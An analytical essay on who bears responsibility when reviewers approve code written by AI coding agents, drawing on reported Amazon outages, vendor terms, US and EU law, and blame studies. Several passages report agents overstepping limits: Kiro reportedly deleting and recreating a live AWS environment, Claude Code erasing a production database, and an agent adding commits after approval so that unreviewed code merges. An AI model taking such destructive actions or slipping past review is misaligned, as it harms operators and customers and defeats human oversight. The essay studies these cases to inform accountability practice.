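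I think the objection is right about single failures, since the shop learns very little about its reviewer from one missed defect. It is less reassuring about the job as a whole. If one change in a hundred causes trouble, a reviewer who approves 20 changes a month will approve two or three bad ones a year. At 40 a month, they will approve about five. Their name will be on twice as many failures, even though neither the code nor their care has got worse.

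## Who sets the reviewer's workload, permissions and targets

Managers, rather than reviewers, usually decide how many changes a reviewer approves each month. They also decide what an agent may do without asking and whether anyone has to approve its work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* quotes instructions from the software company StrongDM that code "must not be reviewed by humans", while the Debian project's guidelines require human review of every pull request.

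The veto argument for the ownership rule depends on reviewers being able to act on their doubts. They can do this only if approval comes before the damage and the company accepts the delay when someone refuses. Two sets of outages at Amazon show what can happen when an approval step is missing, although Amazon and the press disagree about the causes.

### The December 2025 outage

Early in 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported on a failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to an AWS system in mid-December. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" in which the system ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

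The newspaper's sources also explained why nobody stopped it. AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave them the same permissions, according to Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which is normally required. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that this outage and an earlier one involving AI were "small but entirely foreseeable". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI at least once a week, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that its leaders were tracking adoption closely.

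Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed the outage on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that the outage had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool that shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions) that was broader than expected. Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool, or by hand. It called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

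Amazon then added safeguards, including "mandatory peer review for production access", production being the live systems that customers use.

The two accounts can be reconciled. As Amazon says, an engineer with wide permissions could have deleted the environment by hand, but the engineer might never have chosen to. The permissions made the deletion possible, and if the Financial Times is right, it happened because Kiro chose to do it. In its rebuttal, Amazon discusses the permissions but doesn't mention Kiro's choice.

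"User error" also doesn't specify which user made the error. The engineer used the role, but somebody else may have configured it. If an administrator had given the role too many permissions, the engineer at most failed to notice.

*An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes an otherwise similar accident in which the developer, Alexey Grigorev, had no such excuse. He was using Claude Code to update a website. Because of a small set-up mistake on his new laptop, the agent treated the live site as something it could safely delete and erased years of course data, which he later restored with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed the safety checks himself by letting it both make and carry out the changes. The ownership rule fits him well because he was the tasking developer, he chose the agent's permissions, and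 nobody was pressing him for output, but it fits an employee much less well if a colleague set the permissions.

### The March 2026 outages

Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026. During one, customers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, used a weekly meeting to review what had gone wrong.

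The Financial Times, citing internal emails and briefing notes, reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, the notes described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning each affected a great deal at once, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. The newspaper saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting, and the reference to AI had been deleted from the later one, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. CNBC obtained documents in which Treadwell acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

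Amazon denied that AI-written code had caused any of the outages. It said that only one involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools. But it conceded that its systems had "allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact" than it should have had, and said it had fixed the problem and updated its guidance.

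NDTV, citing Business Insider, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" at Amazon, during which engineers had to document each change to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before releasing it. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because the rule covered everyone who changed those systems, not specifically engineers who use AI. The distinction makes little difference to reviewers' workload. If a system needed one review per change before the reset, the same number of changes would require twice as many reviews during it.

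The sign-off rule that Amazon denies would have given the extra work to senior engineers, who may already have been doing much of the repair work. In a July 2025 survey by the technology company Fastly, which Nolan cites, nearly 30% of senior developers said that correcting AI output took up most of the time AI had saved them, compared with 17% of junior developers. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the percentages are probably out of date. A company that requires senior approval still has to free up senior engineers' time for the reviews.

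### An added approver

The engineers in both Amazon incidents were operators, closer to the tasking developer than to the colleague who approves a pull request, so neither incident is a case of a company blaming a reviewer for missing a defect. According to the Financial Times, no second person had to approve the December change. The engineer whose mistake Amazon described in March had acted on bad advice. The December outage matters to reviewers mainly because Amazon responded by requiring somebody else's approval.

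That person could do some good, because a request to delete a live system is easier to notice and object to than the missing line in the online shop's address page. However, Amazon's rule covers "production access", and The Stack points out that Amazon specified neither who counts as a peer nor whether the rule applies to an agent's access. Suppose a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, and the engineer then starts an agent that deletes something important. The record would show that the colleague approved the access, even though they never saw the deletion.

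Defenders of the ownership rule can point out that, according to the Financial Times, engineers chose to let an agent work on a live system without supervision, and that Amazon evidently thinks a second person's check is worth having. But the case doesn't show that approvers catch mistakes, because Amazon had no results to report when it announced the new review.

The term "moral crumple zone" describes Amazon's public explanation better than it describes what the company did. Critics who apply the term can point to the words "user error", which protect the reputation of a tool that Amazon sells. But Amazon changed its access rules after the December outage and its guidance after the March ones, and it admitted that its systems had made the March mistake worse. The engineer in December also had too much power over the system, at least formally, while Elish's operators had too little. The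 published accounts don't name either engineer or report that Amazon punished them.

The case for an accountability sink rests on what Amazon left out of its December statement. The company explained what kind of mistake occurred, but not who configured the role or who decided that such changes could go ahead without a second approval. Somebody made those decisions and could presumably explain them. But Amazon says it reviews every such incident internally, and this review led to new safeguards, so the outage did change how the company works, which a real sink would have prevented.

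The deleted reference to AI is more troubling, if the Financial Times is right. Engineers can't easily correct a cause that someone has removed from the document they are discussing. There may be an innocent explanation, since a cause named in a first draft can turn out to be irrelevant, but Amazon did not give one in its public statement.

### Targets for using AI and targets for output

Nothing published shows that the engineers involved in the December outage used Kiro to meet Amazon's 80% target. A developer can meet a weekly target by asking an AI one harmless question. The target is evidence that Amazon wanted its developers to use AI, but only weak evidence that anyone felt pressed to give an agent wide permissions.

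Other employers have gone further. As He and colleagues note, Shopify, which makes software for online shops, called effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. A reviewer can block an agent's pull request without breaking these demands to use AI, because the developer has still used the tool.

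A target for output affects reviewers much more directly. The company He and colleagues studied gave itself twelve months to double its merged pull requests per engineer. Under such a target, a reviewer who blocks four of the 44 pull requests a colleague opens in a month lowers that colleague's total by 9%. The total doesn't reflect the hours the reviewer spent on those four. He and colleagues similarly complain that the count of merged pull requests "recorded the speedup, but not this shift in who reviews the code".

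Management targets may affect reviewers' workload less than they seem to, however. Output at that company barely changed when the target was new, and rose later as individual developers adopted AI and got used to it. Reviewers would probably have faced many more pull requests even without the target.

Amazon's own engineers have since criticised this kind of measurement. An October memo to the company's software engineers, introduced by Terkowitz (2026) in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, says that Amazon has sometimes measured AI adoption, token usage (the amount of text its AI models process), and "code changes and reviews". It calls these metrics "deeply flawed". Counting reviews especially disadvantages careful reviewers. One who spends an hour on a change and rejects it has done one review, while a colleague who approves five changes unread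 in the same hour has done five.

Amazon still uses the metrics. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) quotes the memo's warning that those "not adopting AI or increasing output metrics are falling behind". The memo tells managers to find out why the 10% of their staff who use AI least use it so little, and to check whether the heaviest users deliver correspondingly more. It describes the metrics as a reasonable guide for engineers thinking about their careers, but doesn't say whether they affect appraisals or promotions.

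Even an unofficial measure can change what people do. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that some Amazon employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb an internal ranking called Kirorank. Amazon abolished the ranking in May and said it had never formally approved it. Similarly, some reviewers will presumably approve changes faster when they know that a manager counts reviews.

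The October memo does give some protection to engineers whose work does not benefit from AI. They should document why and tell their manager, because this is "a finding, not a failing". Reviewers would benefit from a similar assurance, for example that "I could not verify this in the time I had" is also a finding. But declining to approve a change holds up someone else's work, whereas declining to use a tool mostly affects one's own.

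Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, has come to agree with part of the reviewers' complaint. He had earlier told his staff to embrace AI, but in September 2026 he objected to "slop grenades", AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review. A Shopify reviewer who sends back a sloppy pull request can now quote him, but would also need a manager who accepts the delay.

### What it costs to say no

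There seems to be no documented case of a company punishing a reviewer for blocking agent-written code. The Coinbase engineers lost their jobs for not using AI, which is a different kind of refusal. The lack of cases is weak evidence either way. Appraisals are private, and a reviewer who expects trouble may never block a change, but reviewers may also block changes every day without anyone minding.

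*Level Up!* has better evidence on the everyday difficulty of objecting to a colleague's code. Its researchers interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590, who typically spent six to ten hours a week on reviews. Objecting seems to have become less awkward. Of the respondents who could compare their work with the time before AI-assisted coding, 31% agreed that code authors now take comments less personally, and 12% disagreed. Some interviewees felt freer to nitpick because the code's author often passes the comments to an agent.

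But reviewers may now get their first chance to object later. In the same survey, 44% agreed that authors discuss designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. At the online shop, a colleague who heard about the address feature at a planning meeting could have asked which customers would be able to open which orders. If they first learn of it from a finished pull request, asking the same question delays the release. Redoing the code takes the author less work than before, since an agent can write a new version quickly, but the reviewer has to read it all again.

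The developers also said that pressure to be productive added to the burden on reviewers, which could lead to shallow or skipped reviews. The measures they found most helpful included organisational support and resources for review, and having code authors do more of the checking before they ask for approval. Developers who used AI to help with reviews did not report less difficulty keeping up. That may be because the busiest teams are the quickest to adopt AI review, so it doesn't show that the tools are useless. It does suggest that a company can't assume that buying an AI reviewer will give its human reviewers enough time.

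Refusing a pull request is probably easiest in open-source projects, where the contributor is often a stranger. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 60.7% of respondents described low-effort AI-generated pull requests from newcomers as at least a minor issue, and 25.9% as a major problem. A maintainer can close such a pull request without upsetting anyone they work with. In a company, the author may be a friend, or may review the reviewer's own code next week.

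Fear of losing their jobs could make reviewers even less willing to block a change. Roytburg reports that Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, so its engineers had reason to worry about seeming slow. This fits Doctorow's argument that programmers can no longer risk refusing their employers, but nobody has shown that the layoffs made any reviewer approve a change they would otherwise have blocked.

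A company could use its own records to check whether reviewers who block more changes than their colleagues get worse appraisals, after allowing for the kind of code they review. It could also count how often a change that one reviewer has blocked goes through unaltered with someone else's approval.

That second figure matters because a refusal can fail without anyone being punished. Suppose the shop's reviewer writes, "I can't tell who will be able to open this page, and I need until tomorrow to find out." The head of engineering might postpone the release by a day. But if a manager instead asks another colleague to approve the page that afternoon, the reviewer's name won't be on the approval, but the customers' addresses will still leak.

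## What tool contracts, platform records and the law say

Customers whose addresses have leaked may want compensation. The online shop could then try to recover the money from the coding agent's vendor or from the reviewer whose name is on the approval. The agent's terms of service largely determine whether the vendor pays anything, and employment law limits what an employer can demand from its staff.

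### Terms of service

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents, as they stood in February 2026, for nine AI coding tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Cursor. Two researchers read the documents independently and sorted the clauses by subject, such as who owns the code and who bears the risk of mistakes.

All nine vendors give the user both the rights in the output and the responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. Under OpenAI's terms, users "own the Output" but "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness". GitHub's terms require Copilot users to ensure that its suggestions break no law and infringe nobody's rights. Anthropic's consumer terms put use of Claude "solely at your own risk" and limit the company's total liability to what the customer paid or $100, whichever is greater. Under that clause, a self-employed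 programmer who had paid $600 for Claude and lost $50,000 because of its code could recover at most $600.

Replit, Cursor and JetBrains also require users to indemnify them, which means paying the vendor's losses if a third party sues it over certain uses of the tool. JetBrains' clause covers claims about the code its AI produces for the user. OpenAI does the reverse for business customers, covering certain claims against them over its output. Customers lose that protection if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.

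These terms are partly reasonable, since only the shop knows which customers should be able to open which orders, and a vendor that took responsibility for every program its agent wrote would be insuring software it had never seen. But Treude argues that they suit a tool that suggests code to somebody watching closely. The same terms treat a long task that an agent carries out alone as the user's own act, so the vendor takes on no more risk when its product makes more of the decisions.

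The terms also give the ownership rule less support than they seem to. As Farrag and Saber point out, the "user" is ordinarily an organisation, and the organisation also gets the code. If responsibility follows the rights in the output, it falls on the organisation, not on a reviewer who earns the same salary either way. A colleague who only reviews the pull request may not have an account with the vendor, in which case they never agreed to the terms. Developers who do have accounts may see the terms only when they sign up.

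### Nine events in 121 documents

Treude's study covers the contracts but not the products, while Farrag and Saber compared the two. In August 2026 they archived 121 documents, including some duplicates and the documentation for the coding agents Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. They added GitHub's pages on its controls and 18 policy documents from seven vendors.

For each of the nine events between the task and the release, they noted who may act, who the records show as having acted, who has to check the work and what record remains. They coded the consequences separately for each vendor, because no contract divides responsibility by event. For Copilot, the results look like this:

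| Event | Human check | Record that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Task assignment | None, but only people with write access can assign a task | The assignment |
| Plan approval | A person can read the plan, but Copilot does not wait | The plan, in the agent's session |
| Writing the change | None | A signed commit with a link to the session log |
| Opening the pull request | None | The pull request |
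| Running the tests | A person must click a button, unless an administrator has removed this step | None apart from the test run itself |
| Review | GitHub advises it | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approval | Somebody other than the tasking developer must approve, if the project requires approvals | An entry for the submitted review |
| Merge | A person must merge the agent's work | The merge |
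| Deployment | Named people must approve, if the project has set this up | Their approval |

A second person sorted the safeguards without seeing the original labels and agreed on 23 of 25 decisions. The study's eight claims that something is missing from the documentation are less reliable, because other readers refuted five of them by finding the supposedly missing statement in the archived pages.

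The contracts do not cover this workflow. Farrag and Saber searched the 18 policy documents for words that name the nine events. Words for five of the events, including review and merging, did not appear. Words for the other four appeared only in unrelated senses, such as the "assignment" of a licence from one company to another. A contract that makes the user responsible for "output" therefore does not specify whether the tasking developer, the reviewer or whoever releases the software should check it.

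The duty to check also varies between customers. GitHub's terms for individuals require them to review, test and validate output before using it. Farrag and Saber found no such duty in three documents that GitHub publishes for companies with volume licences, although these are the customers most likely to run many agents. Sourcegraph, another seller of AI coding tools, makes its business customers "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use". A company can still have a legal duty to check its software even if its contract with the vendor doesn't mention one.

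### A duty to check, but no record of the check

Where the terms require users to check an agent's work, Farrag and Saber found no documented record that would show whether anyone had. Commits, approvals and merges show that someone acted, but not whether they checked the work. Later readers of the same pages agreed, though the five refuted claims are a reason to treat the finding with caution.

GitHub's audit log, which organisations use to investigate what happened in their projects, records that somebody submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change, asked for corrections or only commented. GitHub keeps the entries for 180 days. Farrag and Saber conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record can't show who endorsed the change.

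That is overstated, because GitHub also shows each reviewer's verdict on the pull request itself, where the shop can look up its reviewer's name long after the log entry has gone. So a company can easily find someone to question, but unless the reviewer wrote down what they checked, it has little written evidence to judge their answer by.

This gap affects the three views of the ownership rule differently. It makes the reviewer an easy target, as Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone would predict, and it can leave a careful reviewer without proof of their care. But it also protects a reviewer who approved the page unread, because they can claim to have read it and nobody can disprove that from the approval alone.

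None of this shows how people behave. Farrag and Saber studied documents, and they found no dispute that depended on a missing record. They cite a study that comes closer, in which Peralta and colleagues manually inspected 717 agent-written pull requests that people had reviewed. Of these, 5.5% of the merged ones showed no visible interaction and 33.1% of the rejected ones showed no reason for the decision, though a reviewer can read a change closely without leaving a trace.

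### Safeguards that a company can switch off

Some safeguards only advise people to check the code, while others stop the work until a person or a tool has checked it. Farrag and Saber listed 15 safeguards that stop the work, three of which do not involve a person. According to the vendors' documentation, customers can turn 13 of the 15 on or off, or let some people bypass them.

The two exceptions are that Devin asks for permission before it releases software through its own hosting service, and that GitHub bars Copilot's coding agent from approving or merging its own pull request. Even on GitHub, a user can ask a Copilot session to fix whatever is holding up a pull request and merge it as soon as the project's rules allow.

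The count of 13 out of 15 gives each setting equal weight and leaves out how many companies use it, so it doesn't show that most companies work without safeguards. Optional safeguards also make sense, since a developer working alone on a hobby project has no colleague to ask for approval. But a company has to find out which safeguards it has. For nine of the 15, the vendors don't state the default explicitly, and Farrag and Saber had to infer from phrases such as "enable this setting" that the safeguard starts off.

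One optional setting can determine whether an approval covers the code that customers receive. GitHub can merge a pull request automatically once it has the required approvals and has passed its tests. Suppose the shop's reviewer approves the address page at noon while the tests are still running. At one o'clock the agent, which has permission to change that branch, adds another commit. GitHub has a setting that cancels earlier approvals when the code changes, and another that requires someone other than whoever made the latest change to approve it. If both are off, as Farrag and Saber infer they are by default, GitHub can merge the new version based on the noon approval.

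The reviewer's name would then appear beside code they never had the chance to read. Telling them "You merged it, you own it" would be unfair, and the administrator who chose the settings would have more to explain. A reviewer is unlikely to know how every project has set these options, and usually can't change them without administrator rights.

### An approval with no human reviewer

Cursor's product for approving low-risk changes uses the customer's risk limit and written policy, and the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers. It will not approve a change if one of those reviewers has found a problem that needs human attention. According to Cursor's documentation, the product doesn't replace a full code review.

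Under Cursor's terms of service, the user is "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with" the use of its suggestions, so a customer who buys a product that evaluates the code is still responsible for the evaluation. Farrag and Saber read 32 pages of Cursor's documentation and found no general requirement for a person to approve an agent's work before it is merged.

They don't see this as a legal contradiction, since people who delegate a task often remain responsible for it. They object that the resulting approval looks like one from a person who has read the code. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks AI agents, but Cursor's approver can act through a shared team account, and they found no page confirming that GitHub would mark that account as an agent.

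GitHub later moved in the same direction. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's code reviewer, which is separate from its coding agent, approve pull requests. The option is off by default.

If such a product had approved the shop's address page, there would be no reviewer to hold responsible under the ownership rule. The developer who assigned the task would still have to answer for the instructions, and whoever set the risk threshold would have to explain why a page that displays home addresses counted as low risk. That seems a better question than why a colleague who had ten minutes for the review didn't notice a missing line. It is also easier to answer, because the threshold is written down.

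### What a company owes the people it harms

The limits in a vendor's terms apply between the vendor and its customer. Someone outside that contract, such as a shopper whose address leaked, has to rely on other law and usually brings a claim against the company that ran the software.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, that company can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm. Introduced as AB 316, it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) justifies it with cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm, but the wording is broad enough to cover a coding agent.

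AB 316 removes one defense without making anybody automatically liable. According to the AI law database AGORA's summary, a defendant can still dispute that its conduct caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and can present evidence that other people or companies were at fault. A plaintiff also needs a separate legal basis for the claim, such as negligence. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites the existing rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

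The shop therefore could not defend itself against a Californian customer by saying that the agent wrote the page by itself. It could argue that the agent's maker was partly to blame. Blaming its own reviewer would not help, because an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work.

AB 316 could also apply to an individual. The developer who gave the agent the task clearly used an AI system. A colleague who only read the diff arguably did not, but the distinction hardly matters for them, because blaming the AI would not answer a charge that they read the diff carelessly.

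The European Union has gone further for some kinds of harm. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) updates its 1985 rules on defective products. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. Software now expressly counts as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet.

An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. A company therefore can't avoid liability by showing that a reviewer read every line. It is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the most advanced knowledge available at the time, but that is much harder than showing that a competent reviewer would have missed it.

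Liability falls on businesses in the supply chain, starting with the manufacturer, which includes anyone who develops software. A self-employed programmer who sells an app can therefore be a manufacturer, but a reviewer employed by a company is not the manufacturer of its product. Volunteers who maintain free software outside any commercial activity are exempt. If a company builds their code into a product it sells, the company is liable for the defects.

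The directive also stops companies from limiting this liability by contract, so a clause capping damages at $100 would not bind someone injured by a defective product. The maker of a coding agent would be liable if the agent itself were defective and, for example, permanently erased a hobbyist's family photographs. It is less clear whether the maker would be liable for a defect in a program that a customer built with the agent. The manufacturer of a defective component shares liability for the finished product, but the directive does not settle whether code that an agent wrote for somebody else is a component made by the agent's maker. It also excludes "the mere source code of software" from its definition of a product.

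The directive does not cover the shop's leak, because a breach of privacy does not count by itself. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. If the same missing check had let a stranger delete a customer's files, the customer might have had a claim.

European customers would instead rely on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which lets people claim compensation from the company that controls their data. In April 2024 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case against juris, a German legal database provider that had kept sending a customer advertising after he objected. The court held that a company cannot escape liability merely by blaming someone who acted under its authority. The shop therefore could not use its reviewer's mistake as a defence against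 customers' claims, though it could still discipline the reviewer.

These laws also affect what reviewers may want to write down. Under the new directive, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A judge could therefore read a note such as "I checked the form but not the code that loads the order". The note would matter little under the directive, where liability does not depend on carelessness, but it could hurt a company sued for negligence. A company's lawyers might then prefer approvals without comments, even though the note is a more honest record of the review.

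### From the company to the reviewer

In the United States and England, an employer is liable for harm that its employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The employee usually remains liable too, so an injured person could in principle sue the reviewer. There is seldom much reason to do so, because the company has more money and often insurance, the customer has a contract with the company, and nobody outside the company is likely to know the reviewer's name. Software failures also often cause purely financial losses, which negligence law in both countries compensates only in limited circumstances.

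The company might instead try to recover its payment from the reviewer. English law has allowed this since 1957, when the House of Lords decided *Lister v Romford Ice*. A lorry driver had reversed into his father, who worked with him. The employer's insurer compensated the father and then sued the son in the employer's name. The judges held, by three to two, that the son had broken a duty to his employer to drive carefully and had to repay the money. The decision caused widespread alarm, so insurers agreed not to bring such claims unless the employee had colluded in the harm or caused it deliberately.

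Other places protect employees by law. German labour courts generally don't hold employees liable for slight negligence, divide the loss between employer and employee for ordinary negligence, and usually make employees pay in full only for gross negligence or deliberate harm. They sometimes reduce the amount even for gross negligence. California's Labor Code requires employers to reimburse employees for necessary losses that result directly from doing their jobs, so if a customer sued a Californian reviewer over an honest mistake, the employer would normally have to cover the cost.

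Freelancers have less protection. A self-employed reviewer may have agreed by contract to compensate the client for mistakes, in which case the ownership rule could leave them owing the client money.

There seem to be no public cases of a code reviewer being sued for approving a faulty change or dismissed over agent-written code. Companies rarely announce why they dismissed someone, and disputes often end in private settlements, so the lack of public cases is better evidence about lawsuits than about discipline. In a similar case, a boss threatened to fire an engineer after features written by Claude Code crashed the product twice, but he was the developer who had given Claude Code the task.

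The 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau, predates coding agents but shows how a company can bear the liability for a failure while an employee takes the blame. Attackers used a software flaw for which a fix had been available for about two months, and took data on some 147 million people. The former chief executive told Congress that an individual had failed to pass on the instruction to install the fix. According to a congressional inquiry, Equifax had dismissed Graeme Payne, a senior manager, the day before that testimony for not forwarding an email about the flaw that more than 400 people had received. The company later agreed to pay at least $575 million.

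A reviewer is exposed to the same kind of loss as Payne, although he was not reviewing code and was far more senior than most reviewers. Employers can fire most American employees without showing good cause, so a manager who blames the reviewer does not have to prove negligence. A poor appraisal or a reputation for carelessness requires even less proof. The legal rules that shield reviewers from damages therefore do little to protect them from the penalties they are most likely to face.

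The law sometimes penalises an individual for trusting somebody else's assurances about software. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many could not use their accounts. A regulator fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023, partly because he had not made sure that the supplier was ready to run the system. Like a reviewer, he relied on another party's word that the work was sound. But unlike a reviewer with thirty pull requests a day, he could have demanded more evidence or argued for a delay, and his senior post made him personally accountable under British banking rules.

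### The AI Act's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act comes closest of any law to describing a fair position for a reviewer, although it doesn't generally apply to coding agents. Its *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, decide not to use it, and stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

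The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This resembles Romanchuk and Bondar's test, under which a person needs both authority over a decision and the capacity to understand it. Support could reasonably include enough time, though the article doesn't mention time.

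Companies don't have to comply with these two articles yet. An amendment to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The deadline is now 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26*. The law firm VdA gives the same dates.

Even then, most coding agents will fall outside these rules. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system can be high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under EU law, or because it has a use listed in Annex III. The list in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III* includes recruitment, credit scoring, policing and the safety of power and water supplies, but not software development, so it doesn't cover an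 agent that writes a shop's address page.

Under the amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system used only for purposes such as automation or quality control, with no bearing on safety, does not count as a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An agent that only helped write software for a medical device would not ordinarily be a component of the device. An agent that a power company allowed to adjust the safety controls of a running grid might well be high-risk.

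Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance. If the shop used an AI system to rate its reviewers by how many changes they approved, that system could be high-risk even though the agent writing the code was not.

Even where the oversight rules apply, they may not help overloaded reviewers much. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the law focuses on the makers of AI systems and so does not adequately address how design and context cause people to trust machines too much. A reviewer who is aware of this bias may still have only ten minutes for each pull request.

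One duty in the Act does apply to companies that use ordinary coding agents. They must take measures to support their staff's "AI literacy", taking into account people's experience and the setting in which they use AI. Under the amended text, they don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The shop could meet this duty with a good course on the weaknesses of agent-written code, without giving its reviewers any more time to look for them.

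## Where blame falls and whether it improves checking

Few reviewers will ever face a court, so what happens to one after a failure depends mostly on how managers, colleagues and customers divide the blame. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone implies that they will put too much of it on the person nearest the machine. Some defenders of the ownership rule expect the threat of blame to make reviewers check changes more carefully. Psychologists have tested versions of both claims, though mostly on drivers, pilots and students.

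### Drivers and their automated cars

Awad, Levine and six colleagues (2020) asked Americans to judge hypothetical crashes in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver steered, while the other monitored and could override. Either driver could be a person or a machine. In the version closest to code review, the machine stayed on a course that would hit the pedestrian, and the person monitoring it didn't swerve.

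Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100. If only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, whether person or machine. If both had, participants rated the person about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. The gap was about 11 points when participants read a realistic newspaper article about the crash, and less than three when a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans did the same. That last figure is the best guide to the general public.

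The gap came from leniency towards the machine. In the first study, a machine that steered into the pedestrian scored 68 if another machine was monitoring it, but 57 for the same mistake if a person was. This fits Elish's claim that the human operator protects the technology's reputation. It is weaker evidence that the operator gets more blame than they deserve.

The ownership rule singles out whoever had the last chance to stop a change. Awad and Levine's participants didn't consistently blame the driver with the last chance to intervene more. In one study they blamed the monitoring driver about seven points less than the one who steered, and in the other four the difference was under two points.

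Ratings like these can't show that people blame the human too much, because nobody knows the right score. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues came closer in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022) by also asking what the driver could have done. Their 250 participants each read about a car that had driven itself for a long time and then suddenly handed over control just before a crash. Depending on the version, the driver was paying attention, was using the car's screen or had begun to daydream.

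Participants recognised that distracted drivers knew less about the road and were less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them about ten points more than attentive drivers. They blamed daydreamers about as much as drivers who had chosen to read the news. The car and its manufacturer each received more than 50 points less blame than the driver.

Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, since people should bear less responsibility when they are less able to act. The participants might reply that the distraction was itself the fault, much as a reviewer is at fault for approving code they know they haven't read. That reply is convincing for the driver who was reading the news, but less so for the daydreamer, because people who watch a machine for hours predictably lose concentration, and the job's designer could have known that. A reviewer whose attention fades at the thirtieth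 pull request of the day is more like the daydreamer.

Other experiments point the other way. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Franklin and colleagues in which people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation tested. It also cites research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard than individuals.

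### Blame in offices and courtrooms

The closest parallel to a reviewer's job comes from banking. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes four studies, with about 1,800 participants in total, of a fictional two-member lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against qualified applicants. Participants weren't told which member had caused it. They assigned the human employee 7 to 14 points more responsibility on a 100-point scale when the teammate was an AI than when the teammate was another person. They seem to have seen the AI as less free to choose its actions.

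The effect also appeared in the fourth study, where participants imagined they were the employee and gave themselves 56 points beside an AI and 45 beside a person. All four studies used a bank and an imagined job, and Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

Nobody has tested whether this finding holds for software. If it does, reviewers would get more blame, both from others and from themselves, for missing an agent's mistake than for missing the same mistake by a colleague. The head of engineering at the online shop should then be careful about treating the reviewer's apology as evidence of fault.

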